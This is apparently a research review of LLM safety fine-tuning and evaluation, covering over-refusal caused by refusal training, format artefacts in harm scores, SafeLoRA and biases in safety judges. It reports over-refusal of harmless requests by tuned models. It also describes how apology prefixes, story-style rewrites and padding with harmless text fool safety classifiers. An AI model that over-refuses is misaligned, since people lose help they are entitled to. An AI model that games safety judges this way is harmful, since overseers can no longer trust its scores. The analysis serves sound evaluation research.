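The explanation-only models were slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful prompts. Llama complied with 6% of the prompts, compared with 2% when trained on both parts, and Mistral complied with 6%, compared with 0%. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, the difference was 2 percentage points for Llama and zero for Mistral.

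One might suspect that AdvBench was simply too easy, since all the rates were close to zero. Kim and Kim therefore also ran four harder benchmarks, some of which include prompts designed to get around refusals. The harmful-compliance rates were much higher:

| Benchmark | Llama, both parts | Llama, explanation only | Mistral, both parts | Mistral, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
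| JailbreakBench | 11% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| WildJailbreak | 19% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| SORRY-Bench | 27% | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| Average | 21% | 20% | 16% | 15% |

The harder prompts show that the models were much less safe than AdvBench suggested, but results on them still don't distinguish the two training methods. Only harmless prompts can do that, because the models differ mainly in how they respond to harmless requests.

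The size of the gap depends on which harmful prompts are used. If SORRY-Bench replaced AdvBench, the gaps for the two Llama models would be 12 and 42 points instead of 37 and 69. The difference between the models would hardly change, at 30 points instead of 32. Neither set of harmful prompts closely matches XSTest's safe prompts, so the comparison between models is more informative than either gap alone. Kim and Kim's tables include no model trained only on the general examples, so readers can't calculate how much the safety examples changed the gap.

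### How partial refusals affect the gap

Kim and Kim set a stricter standard for compliance on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as compliant if it made any attempt to provide the requested information, even after an initial refusal. They counted a response to a harmless prompt as non-compliant if it contained any refusal, disclaimer or ethical warning, even if a useful answer followed. For example, they classed one response to a question about shooting a goal in football as a refusal because it began by apologising that an AI has no physical abilities, even though it then gave tips on technique.

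Under the more lenient rule, the explanation-only Llama model complied with 81% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 71% under the strict rule, which would raise its gap to 79 points. Human annotators counted 74%, closer to the strict figure. Kim and Kim did not publish a lenient figure for the model trained on both parts. A model that has learned to open with an apology probably writes more of these mixed responses, so the lenient rule might narrow the difference between the two models.

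The explanation-only models can withhold harmful help without using a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a judge that looks for such phrases would count the response as harmful compliance. Kim and Kim avoided this error by using a language model as the judge.

### Which part of the refusal causes the harm

Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning of the training responses to the end raised Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 60%, while AdvBench compliance stayed at 2%. The other three models improved by 10 to 24 points. The training responses contained nearly the same words in both cases, so the content of the refusals can't explain the difference.

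The opening of the response seems to matter most. If nearly all the safety examples start with the same apology, the model can learn to produce it whenever a prompt looks risky, and the rest of the refusal follows. An explanation usually has to start with something specific to the request. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of Llama's first-token predictions on AdvBench prompts. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It averaged 0.04 after training on both the refusal and the explanation, and 1.11 after training on the explanation alone.

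A fixed opening can cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, and Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%. The other models' compliance fell by 11 to 20 points. In the safety examples, the phrase had always come before a warning. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, Llama thanked the user, warned that plumbing could be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

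Varying the opening helped less reliably. When 15 different refusal sentences replaced the original ones, Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts rose from 39% to 55%, but Gemma's stayed at 44%. Mistral's rose from 49% to 63%, but its compliance with harmful AdvBench prompts also rose, from 1% to 10%.

Kim and Kim also checked whether length was responsible, since explanations are longer than refusal sentences and so contribute more terms to the loss. They cut each explanation to its first sentence, which left an average of 98 characters, compared with 89 for the refusal sentences. Llama complied with 74% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on these short explanations and 48% after training on refusal sentences alone, so length can't account for the difference.

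However, the fixed opening is not a complete explanation. Kim and Kim also trained models on generic explanations, which referred only to "this kind of behaviour" or "such a request". These must often have begun in similar ways, yet Llama still complied with 66% of the safe prompts. Training on explanations that named the requested action raised this to 80%, and Llama also complied with harmful prompts slightly more often.

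To test directly whether models learn from single words, Kim and Kim chose five that occur in both harmful and harmless prompts: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, they trained a version of the model on 256 safety examples. Responses began with a refusal sentence only if the prompt contained that word, as about 51 did, and the rest had explanations only. They then tested every version on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

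For Llama, the version trained to refuse "shoot" complied with 72% of the harmless "shoot" prompts, compared with 88% to 90% for the other four versions. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal sentence accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence accompanied any of the other words, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

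The pattern across all four models is more convincing than any single figure. In all 20 combinations of model and word, the version trained to refuse that word had the lowest compliance on it, counting two ties. If the words made no difference, this would happen in about four combinations by chance.

Kim and Kim's results also help to explain why Bianchi and colleagues saw more over-refusal with more safety data. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 and tracked Llama's compliance:

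| Safety responses in training | Safe XSTest prompts, 256 examples | Safe XSTest prompts, 2,048 examples | AdvBench, 256 examples | AdvBench, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| Both parts | 39% | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 70% | 2% | 2% |

With refusal sentences alone, the AdvBench score improved by 2 points, but the refusal gap fell from 45 points to 15. A developer who checked only AdvBench would have concluded that the extra data made the model safer. With explanations alone, eight times as much safety data did almost no damage to Llama, although Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on the safe prompts still fell from 65% to 54%.

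### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

Besides changing the refusals, another way to reduce over-refusal is to fill the gap in the training data with harmless prompts that contain the same cues as the harmful ones. In terms of the formula above, each such example adds $-\log(1 - q(0,1))$ to the loss. This term becomes very large if the model refuses whenever it sees the cue.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far refusals spread when a model is trained on refusals alone. The researchers rewrote harmful training prompts to remove the harm but keep everything else. One rewrite asked how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 8B with few remaining safeguards refused 3.6% of these rewrites. After training, it refused all of them. It also refused 96% of looser paraphrases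 that dropped many of the original details.

They then added harmless examples, either about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca or just 248 examples based on the harmless rewrites. The table gives the results for the same Llama model. JailbreakBench has both harmful prompts and harmless ones on similar topics, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The gaps are calculated from the published rates.

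| Training | Harmful compliance, JailbreakBench | Benign prompts refused, JailbreakBench | Refusal gap (points) | Maths problems refused, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80% | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| Refusals and general instructions | 0% | 96% | 4 | 95.75% |
| Refusals and matched examples | 3% | 56% | 41 | 0.99% |

Training with general instructions eliminated harmful compliance on this benchmark, but the model became slightly worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones and refused nearly all the maths problems. So none of the 80-point improvement in the safety score was a real gain. Training with matched examples gave a slightly higher harmful-compliance rate than training with general instructions, but a refusal gap ten times as large.

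Even with matched examples, the model refused more than half of the benign JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 10% before training. Xue and colleagues' figures show this model refusing more often on all five harmless sets, although they write that their method brought refusals below the original level.

Bianchi and colleagues used a similar number of general instructions from the same source, and Kim and Kim used far fewer, without a comparable collapse. Xue and colleagues started from a model that had already had instruction training, and used a separate weight in the loss to balance refusals against harmless examples. Either difference may have contributed to the collapse. Xue and colleagues' judge looked only for refusal phrases, so the 0.99% figure shows that the model attempted the maths problems but not that it solved them.

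### The structured-refusal pilot

Chen and colleagues had the same problem, with the question format as the cue. After their seven-format study, they used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. The training data for their first run contained only harmful questions paired with refusals, and the model then also refused harmless multiple-choice questions. They conclude that it had learned to refuse the format rather than the content, but they don't report how often it refused harmless questions.

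For a second run, they combined 210 harmful questions and their refusals with 210 harmless questions in the same format. They tested the model on 60 new harmful questions and 60 new harmless ones:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 86.7% | 93.3% |

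This is good evidence of a real gain within the trained format. The model stopped complying with the harmful questions but still answered the harmless ones, so it was not refusing everything or giving the same letter every time. The rise in accuracy is only four questions, and zero failures in 60 would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were a few per cent.

The pilot does not show how the model recognised the harmful questions. The harmless questions had the same format, but Chen and colleagues do not say they matched them by topic or wording. A model that had learned to refuse multiple-choice questions containing sensitive words could have passed both tests. To rule this out, they would have needed harmless questions about crime, violence or surveillance, in the same format and with acceptable answers among the options.

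The pilot also didn't include tests of the trained model in any other format. Before training, the model had complied with 8.3% of the Chinese questions in open form and 22.3% when the prompt only labelled them as multiple choice. We don't know how training affected those rates, or how it affected responses to the English versions, since the pilot used Chinese questions. In the formula, the matched examples penalise a model for refusing harmless questions in the trained format, but no term depends on how it responds to harmful questions in another format.

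## Training experiments with one-word and multiple-choice answers

Harmless training data can also change a safety score, even if it contains no refusals. Developers often fine-tune a model on an ordinary task with one-letter or one-word answers, then run a safety benchmark to check that the model still refuses harmful requests. If the model now answers everything with a letter, the benchmark no longer measures refusals, and the score can rise or fall.

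### Four models and five harmless datasets

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues published a broad test of this situation. They fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (4 and 8 billion) on five datasets. The target answers are single letters in ARC, "True" or "False" in BoolQ, and long written answers in Alpaca and GSM8K. Science10k is also multiple choice, but its target answers average 339 tokens because they give the reasoning before the letter.

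The four LoRA settings differed in rank and in the layers that LoRA adapted. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the responses to the 1,840 unsafe prompts as safe or harmful. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out questions from each task and checked coherence with perplexity, a rough measure of how natural a text is.

They argue that a safety result means little unless the model has learned the task, since nobody would deploy a model that hadn't. Their main comparison therefore uses the most accurate LoRA checkpoint for each model and dataset, and leaves out Alpaca because its answers are hard to mark as right or wrong. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard labelled harmful.

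| Training data | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.39% | 5.11% | 27.01% | 6.80% |
| GSM8K | 11.23% | 6.93% | 8.46% | 7.03% |
| Science10k | 10.76% | 3.62% | 14.15% | 5.71% |
| ARC | 10.65% | 6.51% | 48.74% | 35.76% |
| BoolQ | 17.14% | 7.78% | 5.18% | 7.10% |

After ARC training, the rate rose by 22 points in Qwen-4B and 29 points in Qwen-8B, but by less than 2 points in either Llama model. Training on Science10k, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions, produced no such jump. The two datasets differ in size and difficulty as well as answer length, so this is only weak evidence that the one-letter targets caused the increase.

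### Why a letter can become the answer to everything

When the target is a single letter, as in the label-generation method that *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compares with other ways of training small models, a model can lower its loss by learning the format, the content or both. If $L$ is the event that the response is one of the four letters, the loss for a correct letter $y$ after a prompt $x$ splits into two parts:

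$$-\log P(y\mid x) = \underbrace{\log\frac{1}{P(L\mid x)}}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{1}{P(y\mid L, x)}}_{\text{content}}$$

If a model starts with a letter only 2% of the time, but picks the right one 86% of the time when it does, the format part of its loss is 3.9 and the content part is 0.15. Nearly all the early training pressure therefore goes into making letters more likely, and the simplest way to do this is to make them more likely after every prompt. ARC has no prompts that call for a sentence, so the loss never penalises a letter in the wrong place. Science10k's targets begin with sentences, so training on it continues to reinforce them.

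A developer can avoid training the text output by adding a classification head, a small new output layer with one output per label. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rest of the model then only has to make its internal features separable, whereas without a head, training has to shift probability across a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens until the existing text output produces the label.

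A model trained on multiple-choice questions could learn to answer other prompts with letters too, but the loss doesn't require this. The model could equally learn to give letters only after multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, however, that fine-tuned models gave incoherent responses to safety prompts, especially after training on tasks with constrained answers.

### The same failure scored as danger or as safety

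One published example is a request for help destroying evidence of a killing. The original Llama-8B began with a refusal but then gave tips. After BoolQ training, the model's entire response was "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled both responses unsafe, although the second contains no help. Under the SORRY-Bench definition, "FALSE" would count as a refusal.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort a score. Let $u$ be the share of responses that are unusable, $f$ the share of those that the judge labels harmful, and $h$ the harm rate among the remaining responses. The measured rate is

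$$H = u f + (1-u)\,h$$

Suppose that Qwen-4B's usable responses were as harmful as before training, with $h$ still at 27.01%. If 30% of its responses became stray letters and the judge labelled them all harmful, the measured rate would be 48.9%. If 81% became stray words and the judge labelled them all safe, the measured rate would be 5.1%. These are almost exactly the rates after ARC and BoolQ training, respectively. A model could therefore look far more dangerous or far safer with no change in how it treats harmful requests.

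This may not be what happened. In their results table, Vishnubhotla and colleagues underline the checkpoints whose responses to safety prompts had a high mean perplexity, so readers can check for that mark before attributing a figure to incoherence. But a mean over 1,840 responses doesn't show how many of those labelled harmful were stray letters and how many contained real help.

The 5.18% after BoolQ may not be only an artefact. Qwen-4B's rate also fell, to 8.46%, after GSM8K, where the targets are written solutions averaging 288 tokens. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have lowered this model's rate even when the training targets were full answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw harm fall as training went on, and they say the cause is not yet clear.

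Harm rates can also understate the effects of training. Both Llama models lost coherence after ARC and BoolQ training, yet their harm rates barely changed after ARC.

### What perplexity can detect

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside every safety score. To calculate it, a language model reads a text of $m$ tokens and assigns each token $t_i$ a probability given the tokens before it:

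$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A low value means the text was predictable, which people often take as a sign of fluency. A sudden rise after fine-tuning is a good reason to read the responses.

Perplexity is close to meaningless for very short outputs, though. When the output is a single token ($m = 1$), the formula reduces to one divided by that token's probability. The answer "C" has a perplexity of 2 if the scoring model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 10,000 if the probability was 0.0001. The result depends heavily on which model does the scoring and whether that model is given the question. If the fine-tuned model scored its own answers given the prompt, the letter it produces most often could look perfectly fluent.

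In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, though nothing was wrong with them. The values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.84.

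A newer scoring model doesn't remove these problems. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B to measure the perplexity of several example texts. A string of repetitions and a very simple text had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed text that used a word in an unusual context had the highest. A perplexity check can therefore miss a model that repeats itself and flag one that has learned to refuse in three words.

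Mean perplexity is also sensitive to outliers. A single response with a perplexity of 100,000 raises the mean over 1,840 responses by 54, even if all the others are normal. The median and the distribution of response lengths would be more informative, and both are easy to report.

### SafeLoRA and its cost in accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used their set-up to test SafeLoRA, a method for keeping a model's safeguards during fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a small patch to ordinary LoRA. It takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its predecessor, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and treats the main directions in $V$ as the ones that matter for safety. In selected layers, it projects the LoRA update onto those directions and discards the rest.

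For SafeLoRA, they report both the checkpoint with the lowest harm rate and the one with the highest accuracy. Picking the safest checkpoint after seeing the test results biases the results in the method's favour, so the most accurate checkpoint gives a fairer comparison with LoRA. Each cell below lists accuracy, then harm rate.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
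|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.46% / 6.93% | 49.73% / 2.50% | 67.78% / 3.18% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.07% / 3.62% | 67.73% / 3.29% | 69.93% / 6.72% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 72.78% / 8.46% | 78.09% / 6.59% | 79.08% / 6.94% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 86.89% / 48.74% | 84.83% / 4.48% | 85.86% / 5.75% |
| Qwen-8B, ARC | 91.00% / 35.76% | 91.52% / 18.33% | 91.77% / 18.62% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.73% / 5.71% | 67.80% / 6.57% | 75.93% / 9.74% |

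The first row shows why the comparison has to include accuracy. Llama-8B solved 45.94% of the maths problems before any training, and ordinary LoRA added 22.5 percentage points. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint kept less than 4 points of that gain, so much of its safety may have come from learning very little. But the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint kept nearly the whole gain and still had less than half of LoRA's harm rate, so the large loss of accuracy came from the choice of checkpoint and isn't inherent to SafeLoRA.

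The other rows follow no single pattern. SafeLoRA improved both measures for Qwen-4B on GSM8K and made both worse for Qwen-8B on Science10k.

The ARC result for Qwen-4B looks the best, with the harm rate down by more than 40 points and accuracy down by about 2, but it is also the hardest to interpret. SafeLoRA is meant to preserve the original model's safeguards, yet the harm rate ended far below the original 27.01%. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may have started refusing more prompts of every kind, including safe ones. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains only unsafe prompts. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence after ARC and BoolQ training, so some of the improvement in those models could come from their writing sentences again.

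Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found an even sharper contrast between models. They trained on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones, then tested on AdvBench:

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.69% | 60.58% | 62.12% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.50% | 48.85% | 4.04% |

SafeLoRA did not help Llama, but it nearly restored the second model's safety, and that model also followed instructions slightly better than with plain LoRA. The experiments used SafeLoRA's default threshold for choosing which layers to project, so another threshold might have suited Llama better. The judge checked for refusal phrases and counted every other response as a successful attack, so a stray letter would have counted as harmful compliance. Stray letters are less likely here than after ARC training,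 though, because the instruction-following targets are long.

Their results also show that the choice of accuracy test matters. RESTA, another repair method in the comparison, reduced the Llama model's harm rate to 5.19%, but the model's score for following detailed instructions fell to 66.47%, below the 73.57% it had before any fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice test, dropped by less than a point, so a developer who checked capability only with multiple choice would have missed most of the damage.

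### The same content in different formats

ARC, BoolQ and GSM8K differ in subject as well as answer format, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of format. To isolate it, researchers have to train models on the same answers in different formats.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite the answers in medical, programming and science datasets as itemised Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) without changing their meaning. They trained three older open-weight models on the original and rewritten answers, then tested them on 5,000 harmful questions. Models trained on the rewritten answers had a lower harm rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3, medical training raised the rate from 4.44% to 15.34% with the original answers, but only to 4.50% with the rewritten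 ones. The exception was Qwen2 trained on programming data, where the rate rose from 3.22% to 5.72%.

However, the rewriting model had its own safety training and may have changed the tone along with the layout. In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, a few stock phrases mattered far more than the layout. A dataset about Singapore contained thousands of answers with phrases such as "as an AI". When they removed those phrases from the reformatted version, Llama-3's harm rate after training rose from 3.06% to 39.32%.

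Okuda and Tsuruoka (2026), in *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響*, a Japanese paper on training format and safety, avoided the rewriting problem. They took 1,425 how-to answers and converted them mechanically, so that the words stayed the same. The versions were ordinary prose, a list with one sentence per line, and JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harm rate of 6.0% before training, and afterwards it was:

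- 45.1% with prose
- 61.2% with lists
- 72.0% with JSON

The order was the same for Llama-2. This is better evidence that format itself matters, but prose alone accounts for 39 of the 66 points between the original model and the JSON version. Lists also made the model less safe here, whereas itemised answers usually made models safer in the 2025 study. Probably no answer layout is safe for every model and dataset.

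Okuda and Tsuruoka suggest that a strict format is easy to learn, and that the tendency to produce it overrides the tendency to refuse. To test this, they trained extra input vectors to absorb the format, trained the model with those vectors in place, and then removed them. When the model was trained on prose this way, its harm rate was only 8.8%. But it also learned less. The similarity in meaning between its answers and the reference answers rose from 0.863 before training to 0.875, compared with 0.886 after ordinary training.

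They therefore trained again with a learning rate four times as high. Similarity rose to 0.894, above the ordinary model, and the harm rate was 13.2%. This comparison is fairer, and the harm rate is still well below 45.1%. At ten times the original learning rate, similarity was almost the same at 0.893, but the harm rate rose to 56.5%. If they had tested only one learning rate, they could have reported the method as excellent or useless, depending on which one they chose.

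The format of the safety examples matters too. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 instructions in the style of lists or poems, together with 50 safety examples. Only safety examples that matched the style of the other data fully preserved the model's safety with both lists and poems.

### Counting unusable output and testing the deployed format

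The simplest remedy is to give unusable output its own category and report its share of all responses. The tester can then see whether a fall in harmful answers came with more refusals, more acceptable answers or more unusable output, such as stray letters. Length alone is a poor criterion for unusable output because "No" is a proper answer to some questions, so the judge has to decide whether each response makes sense as a reply to its prompt.

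Task accuracy, the second check, also has a format problem. Before training, Llama-1B scored 19.28% on ARC and Qwen-8B scored 23.73% on Science10k, both below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Qwen-8B scored 86.38% on ARC, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain its Science10k score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response format may have led them to underestimate some models. Part of the later rise in accuracy may therefore come from models learning to give answers in a format the marking software recognises.

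For a model that will only answer in letters or single words, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions in that format. A tester can then mark each answer right or wrong. The test should copy the deployed prompt exactly, because Chen and colleagues found that adding a short safety preamble to multiple-choice prompts greatly reduced harmful choices in several of the stronger models. The correct answers also need to be spread evenly across the options, since otherwise a model that always answers "False" could pass.

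### When a model only needs to produce labels

Losing the ability to write freely can be acceptable in some uses. If a company's filter accepts only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" from a model, the model can't give anyone instructions for a crime. In that role, its harmful-compliance rate on open questions really is close to zero, so it would be unfair to call the result an artefact.

The model can still cause harm by giving the wrong label, which the rate of harmful text does not measure. Alderete and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts, using about 29,000 examples. On test prompts from the same source, all their trained models beat a general model with 8 billion parameters that they had only given instructions. But the small models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. They also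 did 8 to 23 points worse on prompts written to disguise a harmful request.

One-word targets may not be the best way to train such a classifier. When Alderete and colleagues trained a LoRA model to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict, accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Adding a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. Because the verdict comes first, the software can stop there.

Users who download an open-weight model may be able to bypass its restriction to labels. A classification head can only output labels, but a model that generates its verdict as text still has its whole vocabulary, and a user can give it any prompt. If the developer publishes the LoRA matrices separately, the user can also run the original model without them. In these cases, the developer's claim of low harm holds for its own filter but not for the downloaded weights.

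## Audits of the judges and the question sets

Refusal training can teach a model to open with an apology, add warnings or write in a new style. Many judges' scores depend on these features, so the model can get a better safety score even if the substance of its answers stays the same. Researchers have tested for this by giving judges responses that people had already labelled, or by having several judges label the same responses.

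### What each kind of judge counts as safe

Phrase matching counts a response as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model can satisfy it by putting an apology in front of harmful instructions.

A trained safety classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled responses. Llama Guard 3 checks for content in a standard list of hazards, including crimes, defamation and privacy violations. The SORRY-Bench judge was fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of prompts and responses, and checks for content that directly helps with the request. Neither criterion mentions apologies, but a classifier can learn to associate apologies with safety if most of its safe training examples contain one.

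A language-model judge can apply its existing idea of safety even when its written instructions define safety differently. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges with altered definitions. Most failed to adapt, and their accuracy fell sharply.

The table shows how three of these definitions apply to possible responses to an unsafe request. Real classifiers also make mistakes.

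| Response | Phrase matching | SORRY-Bench definition | Llama Guard definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises, then gives the harmful help | Safe | Compliance | Harmful |
| Explains the danger and gives no help, with no refusal phrase | Harmful | Refusal | Safe |
| Does what the user asked, but includes nothing hazardous | Harmful | Compliance | Safe |
| Apologises and stops | Safe | Refusal | Safe |

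### Classifiers and writing style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how much style affects four open classifiers. They took 100 responses that people had labelled, half harmful and half safe, and used a language model to rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The classifiers were less consistent, particularly on the stories:

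| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

HarmBench's classifier flagged 44 harmful and 11 safe responses in their original form, a measured harm rate of 55%. In the story versions, it flagged 32 harmful and 7 safe responses, a rate of 39%. If fine-tuning had only taught a model to write in a more literary style, this classifier could therefore have shown a 16-point safety gain, while Llama Guard 3 would have shown a small loss. Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 responses, so a 10-point change means five responses.

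Eiras and colleagues also placed harmless answers before and after each response. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, then labelled all 100 responses as safe. HarmBench's classifier did not miss any more harmful responses than before. This was a deliberate attack on the judges, but a model trained to surround its answers with general advice might cause a milder form of the same error.

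### The effect of an added apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how apologies affect judges in a different task, in which a judge reads two responses and chooses the safer one or declares a tie. They used 11 judges, all models from 2023 or 2024, and 2,303 pairs of responses on five subjects, including misinformation and self-harm.

In one test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each response with a copy of itself that began with an apology. In one published example, the response is a set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, and the copy opens with a statement that a chatbot cannot respond to this, then gives the same tweets. The correct verdict is a tie. They scored each judge by subtracting the share of verdicts for the original from the share for the apologetic copy, so an unbiased judge would score zero. The strongest preference for the apology was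 97% in their results table but 98% in their summary.

A second test compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every response from one model and measured how much its win rate changed. The table shows the results of both tests for eight of the judges, along with each judge's agreement with human labels and the share of its verdicts that changed when it ran again.

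| Judge | Preference for apology, identical responses | Change in win rate (points) | Agreement with people | Verdicts changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 | 67% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 | 68% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 | 66% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 | 71% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 | 62% | 0.7% |
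| Command R | −49% | −8 | 62% | 1.6% |

The 98% figure applies to a choice between two texts that differ only in an apology, so it is not the share of harmful responses that an apology gets past a judge. When the responses also differed in content, the effect was at most 15 points. Neither test measures how an apology affects a judge that labels one response at a time, as Llama Guard does.

The second test resembles a developer using a judge to compare a model before and after refusal training. Kim and Kim found that a model can learn to begin almost every response to a harmful prompt with the same word. If the tuned model apologises and the original doesn't, a judge like GPT-4 Turbo could raise the tuned model's win rate by around 15 points, even if their responses are otherwise the same.

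The usual checks on a judge, repeatability and agreement with people, would not have exposed this bias. Llama 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges, yet the apology moved its win rates by 12 points. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus, but it had the joint lowest agreement with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that high agreement can mislead because, if 80% of the safe responses in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can match most of the human labels by looking for apologies.

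The order of the responses mattered even more in the second test. Swapping them changed the win rate by up to 29 points, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries of several judges, which decide by majority vote. A jury of the larger models agreed with people 71% of the time, no better than the best single judge. The most robust jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because the last two had opposite order biases. It was much less sensitive to the added features than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Voting works best when judges have different biases, but nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology when the responses were otherwise identical. The researchers chose these jurors using results from the same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

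### The wording of the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions, keeping the judge and the responses fixed. Six models each responded to the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm.

Across 12 versions of the judge prompt, DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Some versions told the judge to assess each claim separately, and some gave it the role of an expert, but these planned differences mattered less than the wording. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 points among versions that differed only in phrasing.

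Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The harm rate for that category moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The wording of the instructions may therefore matter much less for refusal training aimed at crime or weapons than the headline figure suggests. Testers can check this by reporting copyright results separately.

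Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate. Keeping the judge's instructions the same in two tests removes this source of variation, but the judge may still make different errors on the two models' responses.

Beyer and colleagues scored 5.27 million responses from 25 models with two classifiers, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that defines a successful attack more strictly. StrongREJECT gave lower harm rates, as expected, but the gap varied by up to 24 points between models. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. A tuned model and its starting point are related in the same way, so subtracting one score from the other may not cancel out a judge's bias.

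Human labels can also remove most of an apparent difference between models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. By their estimate from a published chart, the automated judge scored o1 at 87.5% and Claude at 78.9%. Human reviewers scored them at 92% and 90%. The judge had underestimated both models, but it underestimated Claude by more than twice as much as o1.

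### Different measures and question sets on the same tuned models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's harm rate with the SORRY-Bench judge's compliance rate on models they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. Alpaca's targets are full written answers, so stray letters are an unlikely cause of disagreement between the judges. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harm rate in every model. For Llama-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and last passes through the data, the harm rate fell while the compliance rate rose overall.

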